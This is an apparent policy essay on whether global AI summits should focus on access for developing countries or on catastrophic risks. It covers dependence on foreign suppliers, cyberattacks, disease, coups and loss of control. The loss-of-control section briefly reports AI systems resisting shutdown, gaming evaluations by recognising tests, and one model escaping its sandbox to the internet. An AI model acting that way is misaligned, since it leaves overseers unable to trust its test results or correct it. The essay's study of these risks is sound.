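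The panel suggests testing models on sets of questions and tasks made with native speakers. Translating an English test is cheaper, but the translation keeps English assumptions and misses local idioms, like the Malawian phrase for waters breaking. Native speakers can include such phrases, along with dialects and the ways people describe symptoms or debts. A health ministry could use the same set to choose between products and to find dangerous errors before patients encounter them. Making such a set improves both access and safety, and doesn't require a data centre.

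A government can get help with some of this work. In September 2026, Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija, and transcribe speech in Arabic, French and English. Morocco got help with a dialect that many models handle badly, but the help came from a foreign supplier.

### Would cheap access make poor countries dependent?

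Some campaigners see more use of foreign AI as part of the problem. At the UN's dialogue in July 2026, two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, argued that AI has strengthened "neocolonial structures of development" (Association for Progressive Communications, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). They say the South contributes badly paid labour, minerals, land, energy and water, while a handful of American and Chinese corporations collect the profits and make the decisions. They also say the many summits on AI governance have failed to tackle this.

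They want a path for AI that developing countries lead themselves, and ask for five commitments:

- End "AI extractivism", by which they mean taking labour and resources from the South on unfair terms.
- Apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which comes from climate diplomacy. All countries share a duty, but those with more means and more responsibility for the problem do more.
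- Hold companies to account for abuses in their data and AI supply chains.
- Write rules for data that lead to a fairer distribution of its benefits between countries.
- Invest in global public computing power.

The coalitions say that these corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. A similar share of supercomputing power is located in the United States and China, but location is different from control. If an American company builds a data centre in Nairobi, Kenya's share of the hardware goes up, but the company still decides who may use it and at what price. A summit could therefore report success on access because developing countries host more hardware, even if the same corporations still control it.

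Dependence can do several kinds of damage, and they need different remedies. The supplier may raise its prices once a ministry has reorganised its work around the product. A foreign government may cut off access. In 2026 the United States temporarily restricted access to advanced models, which prompted calls in India to speed up work on "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. Poorer nations may also be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they increasingly rely on, as the UN panel warns (The Next Web, 2026). Finally, Danish warns that developing countries could end up supplying data and cheap labour to an industry whose profits go abroad.

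Open-weight models help with the first three. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer changes its prices or the developer's government changes its mind about allowing access, and local researchers can examine it. But the ministry still needs computing power and will eventually want a newer model. The World Bank calls this opportunity a closing window because the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

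Full independence is too expensive for most countries. Danish cites a suggestion that governments will spend around $1.3 trillion on sovereign AI by 2030, about half the estimated cost of closing the digital divide. A low-income country that spent heavily on its own data centre while most of its people were offline would mainly benefit the minority who were already connected. The UN panel seems undecided. In July it said countries increasingly need computing infrastructure within their borders to stay autonomous, but in its November brief it recommended renting computing power as a cheap way to adapt models.

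Shared infrastructure is a possible compromise. The Oxford initiative proposed a public hub on Indian supercomputers that would offer partner countries computing credits and models in many languages. This would suit India very well, but Barbados might end up depending on India instead of California. Still, two possible suppliers are better than one, and the World Bank also advises against relying on any single supplier.

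The coalitions are right that cheap use and control are separate goals, and that progress on the first can delay the second. Their argument is less convincing as a reason not to adopt useful foreign tools now. A clinic that refuses an American program because of who owns it may have no alternative. Campaign groups also don't necessarily want the same things as governments. Nigeria's minister at Bletchley wanted the country to take part in the AI economy, which could well involve deals with the same corporations.

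### How much of this could a summit supply?

For countries where most people lack electricity, phone networks and schools, the direct gains from an access-first summit would probably be small at first. A two-day meeting cannot provide these foundations. Electrifying a country takes power stations, transmission lines, customers who can afford the bills, and years of finance. Most of that finance comes from governments, development banks and private investors, who can meet without an AI summit. Rural phone networks and schools also take years of investment, mostly from similar sources. The World Bank calls putting these foundations in place a slow and continuous process.

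Summits are better suited to things that countries can share. One language dataset or evaluation set can serve every country where people speak the language, so it makes sense for governments to pay for it jointly. The Oxford initiative also wanted signatories in New Delhi to commit to open-weight models, representative datasets and responsible licences, and proposed pooling patents as health agencies have done for medicines. The summit produced a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which suggests that hosts can put access at the centre if they choose.

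Which countries gain most would depend on what each one lacks. India has engineers and a large market, so more computing power would help it quickly. Malawi might gain more from health data in its own languages and connections for its clinics. Barbados could save money by sharing test results with its neighbours. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a member of the UN panel who runs Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, says in Global Issues' *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert* (2026) that African countries should identify their main problems before choosing any technology. A summit that starts by promising chips chooses the technology before those problems are identified.

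The UN panel also argues that its approach lets countries avoid many of AI's risks by choosing narrow tools and adapted open models. This is true of some risks, since a program that only recognises cassava diseases from photographs can't help anyone write malicious code. But the farmer who uses it also has money in a bank or on a phone, and criminals abroad can attack those accounts with a frontier model that the farmer's government never adopted.

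## Would catastrophic AI risks fall hardest on the states least able to respond?

Defenders of summits on frontier risk argue that poor countries would suffer most from a catastrophe because they have fewer engineers to repair a hacked power grid, fewer hospital beds for an epidemic, and weaker courts to stop a president from seizing power. But weak institutions alone don't prove this, because a state that copes badly with disasters might also have fewer of them, or have less for each one to destroy.

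### How to compare rich and poor states

One way to compare states is by expected loss, which is the average loss across all the ways the future might go, including those in which nothing happens:

expected loss = chance of an incident × share of the country exposed × loss once exposed

The share exposed is the part of the economy or population that an incident could reach. The loss once exposed is how much of that part the incident destroys. A state's ability to respond matters most for this loss.

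Suppose a rich state and a poor state both face a risk of a major cyberattack over the next ten years. The numbers below are invented only to show how the calculation works.

| | Chance of an attack | Share of economy exposed | Loss once exposed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich state | 10% | 80% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Poor state | 5% | 40% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Poor state with half the exposure | 5% | 20% | 30% | 0.3% |

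In a hypothetical example, attackers are twice as likely to hit a rich state as a poor one, and twice as much of the rich state's economy depends on computers. But the rich state has backups and plenty of engineers, so it loses only 5% of what an attack reaches, while the poor state loses 30%. As a result, the poor state's expected loss is higher. It would be lower than the rich state's if only 20% of the poor state's economy depended on computers, and the two would be equal at about 27%.

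So evidence that poor states respond badly helps us estimate only one of the three numbers. Anyone who claims that these states would suffer most also has to address the other two.

The answer also depends on what "hardest" means. If the rich state's economy is worth $2 trillion and the poor state's $20 billion, their expected losses in the first two rows are $8 billion and $120 million. The rich state loses far more money, but the poor state loses a larger share of its economy, which is what most people mean by being hit hard.

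Averages also don't show how severe the attack would be if it happened. It would cost the rich state 4% of its economy and the poor state 12%, or 6% with the lower exposure. A defender of frontier summits could therefore accept that poor states have a lower expected loss and still worry more about them, because they would find it harder to borrow and rebuild.

### Who makes the argument, and on what evidence?

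The fullest version comes from Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI. By highly capable AI they mean systems that match or beat people at economically valuable work, which they expected within five to ten years. They argue that such systems would make existing weaknesses worse in six ways:

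- AI and robots replace the cheap labour that many developing countries sell to the world.
- Armed groups and governments fight more destructive wars.
- Dictators become more repressive and harder to remove.
- AI systems manipulate people who trust technology and have had little schooling.
- Western values built into AI push local cultures aside.
- AI that pursues its own goals kills very large numbers of people.

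Most of the weaknesses are documented in data. For example, Abungu and colleagues cite an adult literacy rate of 66% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020, compared with 89% worldwide, and more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in Africa in 2017. But the larger losses they expect from these weaknesses are a projection, since nobody had built the AI in question. On manipulation, they reason by analogy from research that found less educated people were more likely to believe scientific misinformation.

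Their economic projection also looks doubtful for now, since the World Bank estimates that generative AI puts only 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. Developing countries could still lose export work such as call-centre services, and robots might later put more of their jobs at risk.

Other documents repeat the claim of unequal vulnerability without adding much evidence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls the global South "disproportionately vulnerable" to misuse of AI because of its limited resilience, but cites a paper about a dataset of cultural stereotypes. When the report later returns to the South's exposure, it cites work on environmental damage and labour exploitation, AI's water use, and the supply of critical minerals. These are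 real subjects, but they have little to do with whether a cyberattack or an epidemic would harm a poor country more.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* describes the risks to African communities as "potentially more severe" and refers readers to the CIGI paper. Cecil Abungu is an author of both. The three documents mostly share the same reasoning, so a minister who read them all might wrongly think that three groups of researchers had confirmed the claim independently.

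The claim could still be true, and if so, it matters for companies deciding whether to release a model. Many people who work on AI policy want societies to become more resilient, because regulators won't catch every dangerous model. A developer might then release a model because it believes American banks and hospitals could cope with its misuse. But criminals could use the same model against banks and hospitals in the Democratic Republic of Congo, whose resilience the developer never considered.

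Some kinds of protection spread easily. Airports around the world adopted the same security checks after the September 2001 attacks, and a poor country can install a software fix written elsewhere. Skilled staff, reliable electricity and public trust take much longer to build. Nobody has measured how much lacking them would hold poor countries back in an AI emergency, and the effect must vary a lot between countries. India, for example, could probably adapt to many things that Congo could not.

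### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks provide the best evidence because attackers already use AI for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real attacks. The report grew out of a decision at Bletchley and involved more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two assessments aren't fully independent.

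By July the United Nations panel could cite much stronger AI abilities. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known weaknesses in real software. The best new models succeeded in 83.1% of its 1,507 tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier. With help from advanced models, the makers of the Firefox web browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

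The Firefox figure is good news, since attackers can't use a flaw on a computer whose owner has installed the fix. But a ministry with one overworked technician may take months to install it, and very old software may never get a fix. Developers restricted their most capable cyber models to selected organisations to give defenders a head start. A central bank outside that group benefits from the fixes to common software but can't use the models to check the software it wrote itself.

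Hackers have already used AI to attack governments of developing countries. In December 2025, they used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to attack Mexican government agencies, according to the World Bank. They stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The following year, researchers at Amazon found that hackers with widely available AI tools had broken through 600 firewalls in dozens of countries. The bank adds that AI can cut the time it takes to find an unknown flaw and write code to exploit it from days to a few minutes, which leaves defenders much less time to react.

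#### How many incident response teams are there?

Three days before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). His figures come from the World Development Report 2026.

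According to the World Bank, high-income countries host more than 500 incident response teams, and six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), the main international association. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first counts teams and the second counts countries. A low-income country may also have a team that hasn't joined FIRST.

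The figures are also about two years old, as they come from de Salins and Collett's *Digital First Responders* (2024). FIRST has since grown to more than 820 teams in over 110 countries, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). FIRST's members include teams at companies such as Google and Airbus, so a total for rich countries can reflect where big companies are based as well as how well governments are prepared.

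The share of countries with a working team is a fairer measure. In 2024, 5 of 22 countries in Western and Central Africa and 10 of 26 in Eastern and Southern Africa had one, according to FIRST figures cited by the World Bank (2025). The bank's experts say 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team (Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security, resilience*). The gap is large, even if comparing 500 with six exaggerates it.

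Governments can narrow this gap without first becoming rich. Bhutan, Bangladesh, Sierra Leone and the Kyrgyz Republic have set up national response teams, according to the World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026). Between 2014 and 2023, Ghana adopted a national plan, created a cybersecurity authority and strengthened its response team with World Bank support.

Poorer countries have less money to spend on cybersecurity. India and Mexico spend around $1 per person, compared with $30 in the United States and Canada, according to MEA Tech Watch. India's income per person is also roughly a thirtieth of America's, so the two countries spend a similar share of their income, but that doesn't make them equally safe. Indian engineers cost less than American ones, but much security software sells at international prices, and foreign hackers are just as skilled when they attack a poor country.

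#### Do poor countries lose more from cyberattacks?

Costa Rica's ransomware attack is the usual example. In *Building cyber resilience at national scale*, Assenza, Zhang and Spidalieri (2026) treat 2.4% of GDP as an upper estimate of the loss. They also mention ransomware that spread across several countries in 2017 and cost businesses about $10 billion worldwide. In dollars, that is several times Costa Rica's loss, but it is only about 0.01% of world output.

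This comparison shows how much relative and absolute losses can differ. It doesn't show that poor countries usually lose more, because it sets one country's worst attack against a loss spread across the world. Costa Rica was also an upper-middle-income country whose government relied heavily on computers, which gave the attackers plenty to damage. The same attack might have done less harm in a country that kept its tax records on paper.

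*Who Gains from Cybersecurity Preparedness* (Vergara Cobos, Cakir and Mei Zahav, 2026) found that better defences had slightly larger effects on economic growth in high-income countries. One would expect the opposite if weak defences did the most damage in poor countries. The paper suggests that cybersecurity systems may work better in rich countries. Those countries may also have more digital business to protect. Poor countries could still gain a lot. MEA Tech Watch reports an estimate that a developing country could raise GDP per person by 1.5% by moving from the quarter of countries with the most incidents to the quarter with the fewest.

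Criminals who want a ransom have good reason to prefer rich victims, which should make attacks on poor countries less likely. But other attackers are motivated by protest or espionage, and these motives account for a larger share of incidents in emerging markets than in high-income countries. Public administration is the sector attacked most often in emerging markets.

AI could also make poorer victims worth attacking. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attack takes $50,000 worth of skilled work. Criminals would lose money attacking a town council that could pay a ransom of only $20,000. If AI cut the cost to $5,000, the same attack could be profitable. Rich targets would remain more attractive, but criminals could attack many more places at once, and the chance of an attack might rise fastest in places that used to be the least likely targets.

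Low digitisation protects people, since nobody can hack a paper land register from abroad. But a country where fewer than a quarter of people are online can still be very exposed, because its government might collect all its customs revenue and pay all its teachers through two or three computer systems. An attack on those systems would also affect people who have never used the internet.

### Engineered disease

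The evidence on what AI can do is less direct here, because nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone cause an epidemic. Developers instead test parts of the problem, such as whether a model gives novices useful scientific help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. These results are a reason for caution, but they are far from showing that a novice would succeed.

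The United Nations panel is similarly careful. It says studies show that AI is gradually lowering the expertise such an attack would need. But it can't yet say with confidence how large the danger is, or under what conditions someone might cause a pandemic deliberately.

The argument for unequal vulnerability is stronger for disease. A highly contagious disease can spread almost everywhere, so it matters much less which country the attacker chose. Having few computers also gives a country no protection. Most countries therefore face a similar chance of an incident and would have a similar share of people exposed. They differ mainly in how many of those exposed would die or lose their livelihoods.

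In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers, argues that catastrophic AI risks would fall hardest on the states least able to respond. It says gaps in health care and biosecurity leave the Global South "particularly vulnerable" to both natural and man-made disease. NTI also found that only 27% of the 141 countries it examined had a national AI strategy, and that none of the strategies dealt with biosecurity.

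The count of strategies is reliable, but it measures only what governments have written about AI. A health ministry could have a good epidemic plan that never mentions AI, and a country with too few nurses could have an AI strategy that mentions biosecurity. NTI also finds that rich countries have taken only initial steps, so this gap in written policy isn't limited to poor countries.

As a measure of actual preparedness, NTI points to the Global Health Security Index, which it helped create. The index scores countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. No country is fully prepared. But such scores don't predict deaths very well. The United States ranked first in 2019 and went on to record more than a million deaths from Covid-19.

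Past pandemics give mixed evidence on whether poor countries suffer most. The influenza of 1918 killed roughly 5% of India's population but well under 1% of Americans. Covid-19 was most dangerous for old people, and the poorest countries have very young populations, so many of them probably lost a smaller share of their people than the United States did, even allowing for unrecorded deaths. At any given age, though, an infected person seems to have been more likely to die in a developing country, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses.

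Better hospitals save lives, but a young population can matter more. An engineered disease might kill mainly the old, as Covid did, or many young adults, as the 1918 influenza did. In the second case, the poorest countries would lose their main protection, because their populations are young.

The response to an epidemic also depends on public trust. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* reports that during Ebola outbreaks in Congo, false beliefs about the disease led some people to refuse treatment and others to attack health workers. AI played no part in those attacks, but it makes convincing falsehoods easier to produce in many languages. The same technology could therefore help to start an epidemic and then make it harder to stop, though that combination is speculative.

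### Seizing power with AI

Leaders who want to take power illegally, or never give it up, need soldiers to follow orders, police to arrest people, and censors to read what citizens write. Any of them might refuse. Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI would weaken this check, because a machine under a dictator's control is less likely than a person to disobey out of conscience or to overthrow the dictator.

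Some governments have used AI for parts of the work of their army or police, though none has yet replaced either with AI. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Activists there fear that the police will use the cameras against the opposition. OpenAI has banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election.

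The United Nations panel describes a laboratory experiment in which a model optimised for persuasion shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, where voters hear from many sides and can ignore a chatbot.

Abungu and colleagues rely on political history to judge who would suffer. Around 25 of 45 African countries had one-party or military rule at some time between 1960 and 1980, and by 1977 only four Latin American countries remained free of dictatorship. They add that courts in many developing countries are corrupt, civil society groups lack money, and data protection laws are missing or poorly enforced.

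This history matters because coups still happen mostly in poorer countries. Soldiers have taken power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger since 2020. Poor states may face a lower chance of a cyberattack than rich ones, but they probably face a higher chance of a coup and have weaker institutions to resist it.

Still, past coups are only an analogy for coups that use AI. Abungu and colleagues also overstate the historical evidence when they call it "infinitely likely" that the successors of repressive leaders will feel emboldened to behave like them. Brazil, Chile, Argentina and Uruguay all had military dictatorships in the 1970s and later became democracies.

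Foreigners might also help organise a coup. An AI company might refuse to help anyone overthrow its home government, but have no equally strict rule for other countries. A foreign power might lend AI tools to a friendly general in return for minerals or military bases. Countries that use frontier AI without producing it would then be the first to experience AI-assisted coups, and methods that worked there could later spread to richer countries.

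The historical parallel is Guatemala, where the United Fruit Company, an American firm with huge landholdings, lobbied against the elected government, and the CIA organised a coup against it in 1954. The case shows that foreign companies and governments have interfered in poor countries in ways they would not have tried at home, but it can't show that AI would make such interference easier.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. A government can't use AI to watch people who rarely go online and live in towns without cameras. The most capable models are in the United States and China, so people inside those countries' companies and governments have the best opportunity to misuse them. The UN panel warns that concentrating so much AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". If that happened in a superpower, its own citizens would be the first victims, though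 the rest of the world would also feel the effects.

Civil war is a related danger, but the official assessments barely cover it because the UN General Assembly limited the panel to non-military uses of AI. Abungu and colleagues expect armed groups in poor countries to get AI weapons from foreign backers, from smugglers, or by adapting commercial products. They point out that several governments have been accused of supplying drones and other weapons to the warring sides in Sudan. The supply routes are real, but any estimate of how much deadlier AI would make such wars is again a forecast.

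### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend and people can't stop it. This has never happened on a catastrophic scale, but some of the behaviour that would make it possible has appeared in tests. The United Nations panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and says there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

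The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often recognise when they are being tested, and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model might therefore behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. The World Bank describes a case in which Anthropic's model Mythos got around the restrictions of its test environment, reached the internet and published an account of its escape.

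None of this is evidence about which countries would suffer, so people have to imagine how an accident might unfold. If an AI system disrupted payments, shipping and power supplies around the world for several weeks before engineers regained control, countries that import most of their food and fuel would quickly be in trouble. Poor families would feel higher prices most, since they already spend much of their income on food. Rich governments could buy scarce supplies first, as they did with Covid vaccines.

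But national income would be a poor guide to who suffered most. A farming village that grows its own food and uses cash might manage better than London, where shops depend on electronic payments and frequent deliveries. Barbados might be vulnerable in two ways, since its modern economy relies on computers and, as an island, it relies on ships.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would not hit any country hardest, because every country would face the same chance, the same exposure and the same total loss. The claim about unequal vulnerability makes sense only for catastrophes that leave survivors.

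Abungu and colleagues argue that mass death in the Global South would be especially unjust if it were caused by technology that others had built and mostly benefited from. They also say that extinction would violate the duty to future generations found in many Global South traditions. They don't claim that poor countries would lose more from extinction, and their arguments about fairness and values would hold even if losses were equal. Kenya has reason to fear extinction even if it is no more vulnerable than the United States, since Kenyans would lose everything too.

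## Should countries that build no frontier AI spend summit time on its risks?

A country can be highly vulnerable to a danger and still be right to spend its time on something else. Barbados, for example, has little say over what AI models a company in California trains. If an hour of a Barbadian minister's time would change nothing about a dangerous model, the minister should probably spend it on something else, however bad the catastrophe would be.

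### Why vulnerability isn't enough

People who argue from vulnerability to a place on the agenda leave out a step, which is how much good the effort would do. A rough formula is:

value of the work = effort × influence × stakes

Effort is the time and political favours a government uses. Stakes are what the country stands to lose on average, as in the earlier comparison of rich and poor states. Influence is the share of that loss each unit of effort prevents.

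The poor state in that comparison has an economy of $20 billion and an expected loss of $120 million from a major cyberattack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its diplomats can spend a month either on frontier risk or on payment fraud, which costs the country $10 million. A month on frontier risk would cut the expected loss by a thousandth, or $120,000. A month spent persuading neighbouring countries to share fraud reports would cut fraud by a tenth, or $1 million. The month on fraud would save about eight times as much, even though fraud is a much smaller problem.

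Frontier risk would come first if the diplomats could reduce it by a little under 1%. One small state can rarely do that, but a coalition might. If 50 such states could together cut the risk by 2%, each would gain $2.4 million. But a state would get the same benefit if it stayed at home and let the other 49 do the work. Joining is worthwhile only if the coalition would achieve noticeably less without that state, or if members get a benefit that non-members don't.

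The result also depends heavily on the stakes, which have to be estimated separately and entered into the formula. Someone who thinks frontier AI could well kill everyone would enter far more than $120 million, and then even a tiny influence could justify spending the month on that risk. If they thought this very unlikely, they would choose to work on preventing fraud.

The answer also depends on what else the summit could discuss that needs several governments, such as paying jointly for language datasets.

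### The "apparent bystanders" paper

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) make the most thorough case that these countries do have influence, in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* Most research on preventing an AI catastrophe had focused on the United States, China and Europe, and they asked whether it was a mistake to treat all other countries as marginal. They answered that some, such as India, could be "fairly consequential". Their examples also include Singapore, a rich country, so not all of their evidence is about developing countries.

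They see four ways such countries could matter. One is by hosting the computers that train advanced models. In 2023 India had 18 government-built supercomputers, the best of which ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity there. At the time, about 10 megawatts was enough to host an AI supercomputer. A host government could require companies to report large training runs, fine those that didn't, and send inspectors.

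Countries that build no frontier AI can also influence its development through the people who help train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind the workers prefer. Abungu and colleagues cite reports that workers in Kenya earned about $13 to $16 a day for labelling data, and suggest that higher minimum wages or taxes on this industry would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

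This is their least convincing proposal. Human feedback is also one of the main ways developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so higher costs might lead them to do less safety training or move the work to another country. Abungu and colleagues admit that the leading companies may be rich enough to pay, and that AI systems could replace some of the workers.

Open-weight models provide a third route, because a team in India could train a published model further and make it dangerous. Governments could require such teams to assess the risks and, in severe cases, to get approval before release. That would take capable regulators, which Abungu and colleagues concede most of these countries lack. But they argue that India and Singapore have shown, for example in collecting taxes, that they can run effective agencies when the goal matters enough to them.

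The last route is international rules. During the AIDS epidemic, African countries, with allies such as Brazil and India, pressed the World Trade Organization to put public health ahead of drug patents. In 2001 its members confirmed in Doha that a government could license companies to make a patented medicine without the owner's consent. Two years later they let countries that couldn't make their own drugs import copies made under such licences.

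This kind of influence could raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. Abungu and colleagues warn that developing countries may support weaker international rules and relax their own if they become convinced that highly capable AI is essential to their growth.

They also consider the objection that companies prefer to train models close to home, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4 in Iowa. They reply that being near users matters for a running model, which has to answer quickly, but not for training, which could therefore move abroad. They accept that even if it did, American regulation would probably remain the main way to control American companies. They conclude that catastrophic AI risk is one of several important concerns, without claiming that it is obviously the most important.

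### Have these routes worked since 2023?

Coalitions have made the most progress. The UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Southeast Asian governments created the ASEAN AI Safety Network in 2025 under Malaysia's chairmanship, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), an account of a session in New Delhi. At the session, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency able to enforce them.

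African governments can coordinate through the African Union, but most have little AI safety work to coordinate yet. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* found concrete work on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI in only 26.8% of the African states it covered, and no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere on the continent. The African Union also cannot order a frontier developer to delay a model.

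Control over access to their markets could in theory give countries that build no frontier AI more power. At the New Delhi session, Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, said that middle powers and countries of the global majority could use their pooled resources and market influence to shape AI safety. Digital Watch records no case of them doing so.

Whether this works depends on how much revenue a company would lose by leaving. Suppose a country requires safety tests in its own languages, the tests cost $2 million, and the developer earns $500,000 a year there. The developer would probably leave. If 20 such countries accepted the same tests, the developer would risk losing $10 million a year and would probably pay for them. India's market might be large enough for it to do this alone.

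Kenya stopped Worldcoin from enrolling new users, which shows that a government can make a foreign technology company change what it does inside the country. But Worldcoin could carry on elsewhere, and so could a frontier developer. Public purchasing has the same limit. A health ministry can refuse to buy a model until it sees test results, which protects its patients from a bad product but not from a cyberattack by someone abroad using a different model.

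Data-centre sites have given developing countries little leverage so far, because most computing capacity is still in the United States and China. Abungu and colleagues expect data centres to move to poorer countries partly because governments there are desperate for investment and will offer generous incentives, but a government in that position is unlikely to threaten new investors with fines and surprise inspections when they could build in a neighbouring country instead. Data-labelling firms can move even more easily.

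Minerals are harder to replace. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports to raise the price. So a poor country can restrict the supply of something the technology industry needs. But most cobalt goes into batteries, and Congo's aim was not to make AI safer. A government that withheld minerals to get better safety testing would lose money immediately for a benefit it would share with everyone else.

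Using moral authority takes far fewer resources. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025. The signatories wanted an international agreement, with strong enforcement, in operation by the end of 2026. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* lists Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, among them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has since demanded a cut-off switch for AI. Such appeals attract attention, but governments have not concluded the agreement.

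### Who signed the call for a moratorium?

On 29 September 2026, a group of civil society organisations went further and demanded a worldwide halt to the development, use and sale of frontier AI. They asked governments to impose this moratorium and start negotiating a binding agreement, companies to stop work immediately, and investors to pause their funding. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the statement.

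The moratorium would last until the signatories' five conditions were met. Independent assessors would have to certify advanced models before release and check that people could contain them and shut them down. Companies would have to disclose their safety spending, serious incidents and failed tests. Governments would have to ban AI abilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement fast enough to escape containment. The other two conditions are human rights and environmental checks, backed by legal liability, and strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

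More than 60 organisations and experts backed the call, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. At least one of them, the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, was from a developing country. Its director, Edetaen Ojo, had also signed the Red Lines call. This shows that some people outside rich countries worry about frontier AI, but one Nigerian signatory is little evidence of how widespread the worry is in poorer countries.

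The signatories treat frontier risk and present harms as one subject. They cite experts' warnings of an existential threat, then fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. This is close to what the civil society groups at Bletchley wanted, except that those groups put enforcement of existing laws first and the new call starts with a demand for a halt.

*Centering Human Rights in AI Governance*, a letter from October 2026, gives a better idea of priorities in developing countries. Its 84 signatories are academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, most of them based in the Global Majority. They worry that competition between companies and countries is speeding up AI and worsening inequality, and they want oversight and accountability centred on human rights. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares the letter with three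 other recent ones, though not with the moratorium call, and finds that relatively few people signed more than one of the four. This suggests that campaigners with similar concerns aren't pooling what influence they have. The comparison isn't independent, because Pielemeier directs an organisation that co-leads the project behind the October letter.

None of this binds any government. Nigeria's minister at Bletchley talked mainly about taking part in the AI economy, and a ban on selling frontier models would make that harder.

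### What small islands achieved in climate talks

Small island states have faced a similar problem for decades. They cause almost none of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and could lose much of their land to rising seas. In 1990 they formed an alliance, and later campaigned to limit global warming to 1.5°C when many larger countries preferred 2°C. The Paris Agreement of 2015 committed governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue the 1.5°C limit. It also led to a major scientific report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming, so the islands influenced which evidence the world collected.

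An AI minister from Barbados could hope for something similar, such as an international study of how AI-assisted cyberattacks affect small economies. But island states had more leverage in climate talks than they have at AI summits. Countries adopt climate agreements by consensus, so a group of small states can hold up a text. At an AI summit, a country that dislikes the text can refuse to sign, but the others publish it anyway.

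Larger developing countries also had power because of how much they emitted. India was the world's third-largest emitter, so an agreement without it would have achieved much less. Abungu and colleagues credit India's campaign with helping to secure the principle that rich countries should take the lead in cutting emissions. No developing country is as important to frontier AI as India is to the climate, because a few American and Chinese companies build the models.

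The islands could also point to measured sea levels, whereas the case for catastrophic AI risk rests on laboratory tests and forecasts. It took them 25 years to get 1.5°C into a treaty. Frontier AI changes too fast for a campaign that long, and the treaty didn't lead to the emission cuts they needed. In 2024 the average global temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels for the first time in a calendar year.

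### The case for staying out

Many developing countries have only a few officials who work on AI. If those officials spend a week on loss of control, they may miss a meeting about computing power or data protection. At the New Delhi session, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states can't dictate the rules for AI systems built elsewhere. She thought they could still turn scientific findings into policy and invest in testing. However, Singapore has more money and specialists for this than most small states.

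In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). If these employees need the American government's help to slow their own industry, Malawi's government is unlikely to be able to slow it. A country whose hospitals and banks depend on American models may also be afraid to oppose American policy, especially after the United States temporarily restricted access to advanced models in 2026.

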